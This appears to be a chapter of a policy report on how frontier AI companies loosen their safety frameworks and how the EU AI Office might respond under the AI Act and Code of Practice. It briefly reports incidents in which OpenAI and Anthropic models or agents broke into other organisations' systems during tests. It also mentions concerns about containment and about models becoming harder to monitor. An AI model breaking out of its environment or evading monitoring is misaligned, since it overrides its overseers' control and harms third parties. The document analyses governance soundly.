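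A single document would probably not have saved Anthropic's pause commitment. The Code's changelog and notice duties would have applied, giving the AI Office some notice and a chance to ask why security against states was no longer necessary. But the commitment was unprotected mainly because the Code lets a company drop a promise that goes beyond its requirements. Measure 4.2 would have applied with or without Anthropic's own version of it.

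A voluntary policy also carries some legal risk. California's ban on misleading safety statements could cover a promise that a company publishes but does not intend to keep. A company can avoid that risk by withdrawing the promise, as Anthropic did.

### Whether liability makes commitments vaguer

A related objection to binding rules is that companies will write vaguer promises from the start if they can be punished for breaking them. Suppose Larkfield makes five releases a year, and its compliance framework promises two weeks of outside testing before each one. If the testers run late one time in ten and Larkfield releases the model anyway, the promise could cost $500,000 a year in expected penalties at California's maximum of $1 million per violation, while a promise of "adequate time" would cost almost nothing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is legally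 unclear what counts as a violation, so a cautious lawyer has another reason to avoid exact figures.

The EU's rules create a more mixed incentive. Under the Code, a signatory that breaks a precise promise has also failed to implement its framework, which gives it some reason to be vague. But the AI Office can object to a framework that is too vague, especially if its risk tiers are not measurable. Liability should therefore make companies vaguer about matters on which the Code demands little precision, such as procedures, than about risk tiers.

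OpenAI's documents mostly fit this prediction. The main thresholds are nearly the same in both, but the compliance framework has softer wording on procedure. Under it, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and uses risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". The missing tiers for manipulation are an exception.

Anthropic's rules on security audits are perhaps the best evidence for the objection, because the company covered the subject in both documents. In version 2.2 of the RSP, it expected independent checks of its threat models, audits of a sample of its security controls, and periodic attacks by renowned outside experts. Zhu found no such passage in version 3.0. The nearest counterpart is in the compliance framework, which says controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed" and mentions attack tests and outside risk assessments in general terms. Anthropic's announcement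 of version 3.0 did not mention the move.

xAI made a similar change within one document. Until June 2026, it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie. The new text replaces this with risk acceptance criteria and "a margin of security", which is close to the wording of the Code. The old limit was lax, but outsiders could check it. The Code does not excuse the change, since it requires measurable tiers for loss of control, the risk to which dishonesty is most relevant. xAI seems to have borrowed the Code's general language without the precision that the Code asks for alongside it. Zhu also found no published explanation of this revision, which materially changed or added 44 commitments.

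Google DeepMind's framework became less precise in September 2025, a few weeks after Google signed the Code. The earlier version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example in a threshold for AI research, while the new version refers only to "historical rates". The company had also promised that it "will" update its safety case through adversarial testing, but now states that it "may" do so if necessary. Zhu counted 17 weakened commitments and 7 strengthened ones, so the new category for manipulation made the revision look more favourable than it was overall.

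These examples are consistent with fear of liability, but companies also wrote vaguely before they were liable. OpenAI's April 2025 revision weakened 30 commitments and strengthened 2, months before the EU duties began. In Zhu's sample, 78% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them before California's law took effect, compared with 72% afterwards. If liability were the main cause, the share should have risen. The comparison is rough because different companies revised their frameworks in each period, and it misses promises that companies never wrote down.

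Some companies also promised more once the laws applied. Google DeepMind's 2026 revision strengthened 10 commitments, weakened 6 and added 11. Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments but replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as its response to a high-risk model. Meta has not signed the Code, so the Code's commitments cannot directly explain that change. Liability probably makes companies more careful about procedural details and leads some to use general legal language, but the evidence does not support the stronger claim that it makes whole frameworks emptier.

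### Separating the EU's effect from California's

Most of this evidence cannot be attributed to one law. Anthropic published its compliance framework after the EU duties began to apply and shortly before California's did. OpenAI published its own in May 2026, after California's law took effect but before the Commission could enforce the EU's. In version 3.0 of the RSP, Anthropic names California's Senate Bill 53 as an example of the laws it handles in separate documents, which suggests that California influenced the separation at least as much as the EU did. METR marks the passages in its example framework that come from the Californian law, but companies do not mark theirs.

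Some of the content can still be traced to a single jurisdiction. OpenAI's figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion come from California's definition of catastrophic risk, and its promise to publish a justification within 30 days also comes from California law. The requirement to keep the framework state of the art comes from the Code.

Anthropic's treatment of harmful manipulation is the clearest sign of an EU effect. Manipulation is one of the four risks in the Code, but California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include it. Anthropic did not list manipulation among the risks covered when it introduced its compliance framework in December 2025, but its Transparency Hub listed it by July 2026. The RSP still has no threshold for manipulation, so Anthropic appears to have added the category to the document it maintains for regulators because the Code required it.

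## What the AI Office can do about a weakened framework

The AI Act does not forbid a company from loosening its safety framework, so to act against one that does, the AI Office would have to show that the company had broken some other rule. In its first four months with enforcement powers, the Office questioned companies about security, outside testing and monitoring. There is no public sign that it has challenged a company's revision of its framework.

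### What the legal wrong would be

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- ignores a formal request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to carry out a measure the Commission has requested;
- denies the Commission access to a model it wants to evaluate.

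Neither the Code nor a company's framework appears on this list. If Larkfield edits its framework to cut the outside testing of its filter from two weeks to three days, the edit itself is not an infringement. To establish an infringement, the Commission would have to show that Larkfield, by testing for only three days, failed in its duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate systemic risks.

If Larkfield keeps the rule and releases the model after three days anyway, it breaks the Code, but the Commission would still have to prove a failure under Article 55. That would be easier to prove because Larkfield itself wrote that the filter needed two weeks of testing. If Larkfield edits the rule first, the old text still counts as evidence, but Larkfield can argue that it has since learned that the filter needs less testing.

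A company can also infringe Article 55 while fully complying with its framework, if the framework is too weak for the risks its models pose.

### What signing the Code adds

Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to argue that it complies with the Act, but the AI Office can still reject that argument. Article 55, in the text that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, reserves the "presumption of conformity", under which regulators assume that a company complies, for harmonised standards. *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) also says in its objectives that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that the Code itself offers the presumption, a common reading that overstates what signatories get.

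By the same logic, a signatory that breaks the Code has not automatically broken the Act. But it can no longer rely on the Code to show compliance on that subject, so it would presumably have to show that what it did instead was adequate. Meta, which never signed the Code, has to do this on every subject.

Signing the Code also affects how the Commission treats a company. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) reports that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust, while other companies can expect more frequent and more detailed requests for information. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take a company's commitments under the Code into account, but Article 101 does not specify whether they should raise or lower the fine. A company would surely ask for a reduction if it had kept its commitments, but would have a weak case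 if it had quietly dropped them.

### Asking for information

Suppose Larkfield has raised its threshold to "three times as well" and released its new model without the filter. The AI Office suspects this was a mistake or worse.

The AI Office's first formal step, a request for information, needs no evidence of wrongdoing. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for any documentation the company drew up under Article 55, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. It must state its legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Larkfield, as a signatory, has already handed over both versions of its framework, so the useful questions are about how and why the framework changed, such as who proposed the new threshold, whether anyone objected, and what the company knew at the time about its next model.

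The Commission can also fine a provider for a half-truth in its answer to a formal request. When Larkfield cut its testing period in the earlier example, its changelog entry left out the scheduling problem that had prompted the cut. Article 101 has no penalty for an incomplete changelog. But if the AI Office asked about the cut under Article 91 and Larkfield just repeated the entry, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete answer, up to the same maximum as for infringing Article 55. An incomplete answer would be far easier to prove than a badly chosen threshold, because a few internal emails could be enough evidence.

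### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the company's answers are insufficient or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires the Office to consult the AI Board first and allows the Commission to appoint independent experts. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure and lets the Commission request the model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the company's own employees have. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging of the evaluators' activity.

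The AI Office can use these powers more effectively when a company drops a safeguard than when it raises a threshold. If Larkfield has removed its filter, a few biologists with access to the model could probably show within days that it answers dangerous requests. But to check the model against the threshold, the AI Office would have to repeat Larkfield's trial on novices, with hundreds of people in each group. Even a perfect measurement would not settle whether "three times" was an acceptable threshold.

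### Requesting measures

If an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, the Commission can request mitigation measures under Article 93 of the AI Act. Although this is called a request, a company that refuses can be fined. The Commission could ask Larkfield to restore the filter if it had good evidence that the unfiltered model was dangerous enough. It would not have to prove that Larkfield had broken the Code or justified its threshold badly.

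Correcting the framework itself is harder. Article 93 also lets the Commission request, without a prior evaluation, measures to bring a company into compliance, but only with the obligations in Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and a company's representative in the EU. This power does not extend to the obligations in Article 55. The Commission therefore seems unable to order a company to restore an old threshold or add missing risk tiers merely because its framework falls short.

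One of the Act's recitals, also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, supports a broader power because it describes requests for appropriate measures as a way to enforce the obligations of general-purpose model providers, without excluding any obligation. The Commission could cite this passage, but a recital can only help interpret a list of articles, not add one to it.

Article 93 also allows the Commission to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. These measures are the harshest but have the fewest written conditions, since the article requires only that they be "necessary and appropriate". EU law would also require them to be proportionate. Recalling a model because its provider shortened a testing period would almost certainly be disproportionate, but recalling an unfiltered model that helps novices make weapons might not be.

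In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. The implementing regulation requires a risk of serious damage, for example to health, and a prima facie finding that the company has infringed the Act. The AI Office cannot veto revisions to a framework, but if Larkfield sent it a framework without the filter a week before a release, the Commission could use this power to stop the release.

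#### Commitments that a company cannot edit

A company under suspicion can offer to implement particular safeguards, and the Commission can make the offer binding by decision. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their conduct.

This procedure comes closer than anything else in the Act to stopping a company from weakening its safety commitments. Suppose Larkfield offered to keep its filter on every model past "twice as well" and the Commission accepted. Larkfield could still edit its framework, but the edit would no longer release it from the promise, and the Commission could reopen the case if Larkfield broke it. However, only that promise would be binding, and only because Larkfield had offered it, probably to avoid something worse. The Commission could not use the procedure to force a company to keep its whole framework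 unchanged.

### Proving a case for a fine

To fine Larkfield over the revision, the Commission would have to find that the company infringed Article 55 at least negligently. The missing filter would give the Commission a reasonable case. Larkfield had explained to the AI Office why a model past "twice as well" needed the filter, so it could hardly claim that it had overlooked the danger. The Commission would have a weaker case if Larkfield had raised the threshold but kept other good safeguards, because it would then have to dispute the meaning of the trial results with the people who ran the trial.

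The Commission must also send the company its preliminary findings and allow it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine. Because the Court can review the whole case afresh, the Commission has good reason to prefer cases it can prove from documents.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and each formal request restarts the period, up to a normal limit of ten years. A company therefore can't treat the AI Office's silence about a revision as approval. If Larkfield loosened a safeguard in 2027 and an accident exposed the change in 2030, the Commission could still fine Larkfield for the change.

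### What the Commission has done since August 2026

Accounts of the first information requests give different dates, mostly because they describe different events. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, published on 26 August, reports that Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) gives 1 September, the date of a press briefing at which the Commission confirmed the requests.

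Accounts also differ on who received the questions. The figure of more than 30 companies is for the questions about copyright. The questions about safety went to a smaller group, which Virkkunen described to Euractiv as some developers of the "most advanced" models. Others received none because the Commission had already been in close contact with them. Virkkunen did not name the recipients.

The safety questions covered three subjects:

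- how companies protect their models and infrastructure, including against theft by people or by AI;
- how much access they give outside evaluators, and what they do with safety advice from outside;
- how they monitor the use of a model after release.

In October, Virkkunen told the Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise on enforcement, that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes from these remarks. All of these subjects belong in a framework under the Code, so the answers could show that a company does less than it used to. But as Virkkunen described them, the questions concern what companies do now, not how their documents have changed.

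The later steps all followed from the summer's incidents, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that models could be recalled in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of the Euronews report, the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests.

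In November the Commission asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps within the month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the Commission's reply that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers.

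No publicly known request from the AI Office concerns the loosening of a framework. The November question about changed practices comes closest. The AI Office could follow it up by asking, for example, why OpenAI has shown no sign of adding its new internal monitoring to its compliance framework. The AI Office doesn't publish its requests, so it may have raised such points privately.

#### The research exemption

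The investigations could also settle how much of a framework the Commission can enforce. The Act exempts research activities, and both companies' incidents happened during tests. Constantin reports that some lawyers therefore think the incidents fall outside the Act. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

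If the lawyers are right, the Commission would struggle to fine a company for weakening promises about how it trains, tests and uses models internally before release. These promises include some that companies have fought over most, such as whether to pause training. The Commission would have a stronger legal basis for fining a company that weakened its promises about released models.

### Whether informal pressure is enough

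The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with companies as the AI Office's first tool of choice, and says the Office may use formal powers where these dialogues are not sufficient.

There is a good case for dialogue, because it doesn't require the AI Office to prove an infringement or get round the gap in Article 93. The Office holds the unredacted versions of a signatory's framework, so it can compare the old threshold with the new one and ask why it changed. The company will need the same officials' goodwill for its next model and knows they can turn an informal question into a formal one. If the change is small, the company may find it easier to restore the old wording than to defend the new wording.

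Christoph finds some support in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the law's risk management duties taking effect, and later against TikTok, Meta and others. None of these cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says platforms began to take compliance more seriously. But the proceedings were public, so they are better evidence for public pressure than for private dialogue.

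The effect of quiet dialogue on AI is hard to judge. The AI Office held such talks for a year before August 2026. During that year, Anthropic revised the tiers in its compliance framework, and OpenAI published a framework with no tiers for harmful manipulation. The talks may have prevented worse changes, or the AI Office may not have objected to the changes that were made. Outsiders, including competitors, cannot tell which, so a private success does little to deter other companies.

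Sceptics doubt that the AI Office has the staff to challenge a company's technical judgment. Stan reported in July that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 staff. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, counts 40 people working on AI safety. The Code's drafters had asked for 100. Christoph cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommends having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph also notes that the 2026 amendments were set to give the AI Office further duties over AI systems built on these models.

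If the rules cover 5 to 15 providers, as the drafters assumed, 36 people works out to between two and seven per provider. That is enough to read every framework and compare it with the last version, which might take one person a day or two, but far too few to rerun a company's experiments. Martino Lena argues that the AI Office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because providers set so many of the criteria themselves. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, The Future Society, Pour Demain and others make the related complaint that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

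Outside help could cover part of the shortage. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert about a model, which can lead to the use of any of the formal powers. The Commission can also hire evaluators, but Christoph thinks few are qualified. The implementing regulation narrows the choice further by requiring the Commission to consider any contracts evaluators have had with providers in at least the past 12 months.

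The whistleblower tool that the European Commission launched may be the most useful addition for dealing with weakened frameworks. Only Larkfield's staff knew that a scheduling problem had prompted the cut in testing, so the AI Office would learn more from one employee's report than from weeks of reading.

The AI Office's priorities matter too. Before enforcement began, Borak (2026), in *AI giants get compliance warning as key EU AI Act enforcement starts*, expected the Office to start with safety and security problems that were widespread among providers. It has since had to deal with the break-ins. A change to one company's threshold that was not linked to an accident would be a low priority compared with either.

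The AI Office is therefore more likely to act against some kinds of weakening than others. If a company has dropped a working safeguard or left out something the Code plainly requires, the AI Office can make its case from the documents or a short test, and a private letter may well be enough. If a company has raised a threshold and has a respectable argument for doing so, contesting the change would take scarce experts months, and the result in court would be uncertain. The sceptics are probably right that the AI Office would let most such changes pass. OpenAI's missing tiers for manipulation are a much easier case because the gap is visible in the public text. OpenAI had not published any such tiers by early December.

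## Whether the EU minimum can be lowered or avoided

The argument for EU law depends on the assumption that the rules will stay as strict as they are. Its sixth premise is that companies cannot easily escape them. Both claims are only partly true. The drafters softened several rules about frameworks before finishing the Code, and any company can decline to sign a stricter version later. A provider that refuses to sign is still bound by Article 55, but only for models it places on the EU market. Article 55 may therefore not apply while a company has released a model only outside the EU or uses it only internally.

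### From the third draft to the final Code

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, released in March 2025, is stricter than the final text of four months later on three rules relevant to the weakening of safety frameworks.

The first concerns revision. Under the draft, signatories "shall improve over time the effectiveness of the Framework", partly by adopting the best known methods and taking other companies' published frameworks into account. Under the final Code, they update it "as appropriate" and keep it at least state of the art. The draft rule came close to prohibiting companies from weakening their frameworks. If Larkfield had cut its outside testing from two weeks to three days, the AI Office could have asked how this made the framework more effective, even if three days met the state of the art. But because the rule applied to the framework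 as a whole, Larkfield could still have pointed to improvements elsewhere.

The draft was also stricter about risk tiers. For each of the four main risks, a company had to name at least one tier at which it considered the risk unacceptable, particularly without safeguards. It also had to describe when and how it would stop developing or selling a model. The final Code requires a company only to name a tier that the model has not yet reached and explain how it uses its tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable. An outsider could have checked a named unacceptable tier more easily than a general method of judgment.

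ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) welcomes the removal of the unacceptable tier. ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that took part in the drafting, thought the tier set too high a threshold for action, because a company would have had to act only when a model was heading for that tier and no effective safeguard existed. This objection doesn't fit the third draft well, since companies also had to explain how they would recognise an unacceptable risk independently of the tiers. ALLAI's more basic objection, that no systemic risk is acceptable and that companies should not be the ones to decide what is acceptable, also applies to the final Code.

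The draft set a minimum security level of 3 on RAND's scale. A company that reasonably foresaw attackers of the next strength up would have had to work towards level 4 and put it in place. The final Code instead describes the attackers to protect against and lets the company add others it expects. According to Future of Life Institute, the company's Model Report must still explain how far its protections match guidance such as RAND's. In February 2026, Anthropic turned level 4 into a recommendation. That would have been harder under the draft, because Anthropic would have had to argue that it did not foresee attackers strong enough to require level 4. But according to an example in the draft, level 4 protections did not yet exist, so the rule might have required something no signatory could deliver.

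The second draft put risk tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", which would have shown whether Larkfield's "three times as well" was laxer than Osterby's threshold. The drafters dropped this rule before March because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways. Later versions also weakened the publication requirement. The second draft required companies to publish redacted frameworks, the third required this only where necessary to assess or mitigate risk, and the final Code requires only summaries, under the same condition.

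Some changes went against the companies. After providers complained about paperwork, the third draft dropped the duty to assess whether a company had kept to its framework and the requirement to update Model Reports at fixed intervals. The final Code restored both, with updated reports normally due every six months for the most capable models. However, the draft would have required companies to send each framework assessment to the AI Office within five business days, while the final Code requires them to send it only if the Office asks.

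### The claim of privileged access

*How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), published ten days before the Code, claimed that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text, which about 1,000 other participants could not see. Nemitz had retired from a senior post at the Commission that year and Oueslati worked for The Future Society, so both knew the process well, but their article offers no documents to support the claim. ALLAI gives a partly similar account, in which a few rounds of open feedback gave way to several closed-door workshops with providers.

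The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) publicly announced dedicated workshops for providers and for member states, along with others the chairs planned for civil society and for companies that build on the models. This announcement of the draft predates the complaint and does not address early access to the text. When the chairs published the final chapter in July, they wrote that it incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts and had required "difficult trade-offs". Their statement does not mention the alleged access either.

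The companies plausibly had more influence than anyone else, since the Commission needed their signatures. That doesn't show which clauses they changed, and the return of the six-monthly reports suggests they did not get everything they wanted. In the spring, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, still objected that parts of the text were inflexible and went beyond the Act.

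Nemitz and Oueslati also argue, more importantly for the future, that if officials measure success by signatures, a company can bargain for a weaker text by threatening not to sign. The law firm Slaughter and May reported that several large providers had said they would not sign the second draft. Meta announced its refusal in February 2025, months before the final text existed, so it is doubtful that any concession would have persuaded it to sign. The threat is more useful to a company that would sign a weaker text.

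### How the Code can change

Article 56 provides for the AI Office and the AI Board to review the Code regularly, and the Office may encourage updates. But under the preamble that the European Commission published with the third draft, an update would apply only to the signatories that sign it. Companies have little reason to refuse a laxer version but could refuse a stricter one, so the Code is easier to loosen than to tighten. The main protection against a laxer version is that the AI Office and the Board would have to find it adequate.

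A company that refused an update could rely on the version it had already signed only as long as the AI Office still considered that version adequate. The chairs wanted a review about every two years, which would put the first in mid-2027. They also wanted emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. The third draft reserved these for an imminent threat of large-scale, irreversible harm and left the procedure undecided. An emergency update seems unlikely to bind a company immediately if the company has to sign it first.

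Guidance is a faster way to change what the Code requires. Signatories accept that the safety chapter is to be read together with any AI Office guidance on the Act, so the Office could explain what makes a tier "measurable", or how large a safety margin should be, without collecting new signatures. It could also interpret those terms leniently. The Office discusses the Code's application with signatories in its Signatory Taskforce. These discussions can settle practical questions quickly, but an interpretation acceptable to all participants may not be the strictest one.

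Harmonised standards could eventually replace the Code, which the draft preamble calls a possible "bridge" to them. Suppose a future standard let Larkfield test its filter for three days, while the Code implied two weeks. Larkfield would have good reason to switch, and would also gain a presumption of conformity. The Commission could prevent this by declining to publish the standard's reference in the Official Journal, since the presumption depends on publication. Standards for high-risk AI systems have come late, so the Code may well last longer than its drafters expected.

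### What the 2026 amendments did

The late standards were one reason for the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act that took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendments mainly postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The first of those duties would otherwise have applied six days after the amendments took effect. According to the recitals of the amending regulation, the changes ease compliance without reducing protection. Companies gave similar reasons for some of their own revisions, and they also often changed a rule just before it was due to take effect. Unlike companies, legislators had to make the change in public and get two institutions to agree to it.

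The amendments did not change when the duties for general-purpose models apply. They also clarified the AI Office's role where one company develops both a model and the system built on it, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. That clarification may help with safeguards such as Larkfield's filter, which a company can build into its product instead of the model.

The important loss for frameworks is the Commission's power to give a code general validity. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission could use that power if companies refused to sign, adopting the Code without their agreement and perhaps in a more rigorous version. The Commission could still write common rules, but only if the AI Office first found the Code inadequate, and the Commission has defended the Code for more than a year.

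The Commission can also change how many companies the rules cover. The chairs wanted it to raise the computing threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or to announce that it would enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier models. ALLAI worries instead that the threshold could be too high, because an efficient model trained with a tenth of that computing power could still be dangerous if someone adapted it for manipulation. Raising the threshold would free some companies from the duty to mitigate systemic risk without changing the Code, although the Commission could still apply the duty to particular models by designating them.

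The table compares the effort needed to change each kind of rule.

| What changes | Who decides | How long it takes | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| A voluntary policy | The company, often its board | As long as the company likes | Staff and the public, usually afterwards |
| A compliance framework | The company | As long as the company likes | The AI Office, after the company confirms the change |
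| Guidance on the Code | The Commission | No fixed period | Companies and others, if the Commission consults them |
| The Code | Its drafters, then each company that signs | About nine months for the first version | The AI Office and the Board, and any company by not signing |
| The Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | Just over seven months for the 2026 amendments | Parliament or Council, by voting it down |

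Amending the Act took less time than writing the Code. Cooley dates the Commission's proposal to 19 November 2025 and the final adoption to 29 June 2026. That is about seven months, whereas the original Act took years. The amendment may have moved quickly because industry and member states had both raised concerns about the pace of implementation. The Act's main protection against weakening is the number of people who must agree to a change, much more than the time a change takes.

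### Refusing to sign, signing in part and withdrawing

A company that refuses to sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55 and has to prove compliance in another way. ALLAI expects this to mean gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation, with more scrutiny from the regulator. But the Code's rules on revision do not apply to the company. Meta did not sign, so when it replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" in its 2026 policy, the Code did not require it to send the AI Office a changelog, or a copy of the new text within five business days. The Office can still demand documents from Meta, but it has to know which ones to request.

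Nemitz and Oueslati argue that companies could also face liability in the United States, where courts could treat failure to follow the Code as a lack of reasonable care and award punitive damages after an accident. This would give even Meta a reason to follow the Code's standards. This is a prediction, though, and a company could respond that its own precautions were equally good.

xAI signed only the safety chapter, so partial signature gave it no freedom over its framework. But its choice shows that companies can sign by chapter, and another company could do the reverse. It would accept the rules on transparency and copyright, call itself a signatory, and be in Meta's position on safety. Anyone who relies on a list of signatories therefore needs to check which chapters each company signed.

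Withdrawing would have much the same effect as never signing. The safety chapter's commitments set no minimum term, so a company that expected to break one could leave first, just as it could edit its framework first. But the AI Office would still have the frameworks and Model Reports the company had already submitted, and a sudden exit would be an obvious reason to reread them. The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026, compared with the 26 companies that Kroet reported a year earlier. A few companies may have left or merged, or the two counts may have used different methods. All the large developers that ALLAI named as signatories in August 2025 were still on the list.

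### Keeping a model off the EU market

A model that a company never places on the EU market is outside the Act, so Article 55 does not apply to it. The third draft stated that signatories "need not notify the AI Office" about such models. California's law may still apply to the company, as may the EU's rules for its other models.

Releasing a model late in the EU may cost a company far less than staying out permanently. Suppose Larkfield's new model would earn $10 million a week worldwide, including $2 million in the EU, and outside evaluation would take four more weeks. Delaying the release everywhere would cost $40 million, while delaying it only in the EU would cost $8 million. Staying out of the EU for a year would cost $104 million. Compared with a worldwide delay, the EU-only delay cuts the cost of obeying the rule by four fifths, and Larkfield can present it as careful compliance.

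This weakens the protection more than it might seem to, because the most serious risks cross borders. During those four weeks, a person outside the EU could use the unfiltered model to plan an attack inside it. The Code also covers development before the EU release. If Larkfield is a signatory and intends to sell the model in the EU later, the AI Office could therefore ask why Larkfield accepted a risk in one market while still assessing it for another, though probably only after the release outside the EU.

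In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which process images as well as text, from the EU and blamed regulatory uncertainty. This shows that a large developer will forgo the EU market for some products. But the dispute was mainly about data protection, so it does not show that Article 55 would be enough to make a developer do so.

### Using a model only inside the company

A company can also keep a powerful model for its own staff. It gives up direct sales, but may value the model more as a tool for building the next one. Recital 97 of the Act treats a company's own model as on the market once the company builds it into a product it sells. The recital makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. If Larkfield uses a model to write the code and training data for its next product,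 it will call that internal research. The AI Office could reply that the product would not exist without the model. The recital does not settle the question.

The third draft would have given the AI Office more information about such models. Signatories would have had to consider notifying the Office if they put one into significant internal use, or used it solely to develop another model for the EU market. For models they intended to sell, they would have had to send the Office a separate assessment within four weeks of notifying it, and sometimes update that assessment during development. The draft's examples of serious risks at that stage included AI that made researchers five times as productive. ALLAI warns that internal models can leak, insiders can misuse them, and poorly designed development environments can fail to contain them. Such a containment failure occurred when OpenAI's agents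 broke into Hugging Face.

Under the final Code, companies provide most of this information with their next product. A Model Report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop or evaluate other models, and how it plans to use other AI models to develop the model further over the following six months. Larkfield could therefore spend a year internally running a model that exceeds the company's biological weapons threshold, with whatever safeguards it chose, and the AI Office might first read about that model in the Model Report on its successor.
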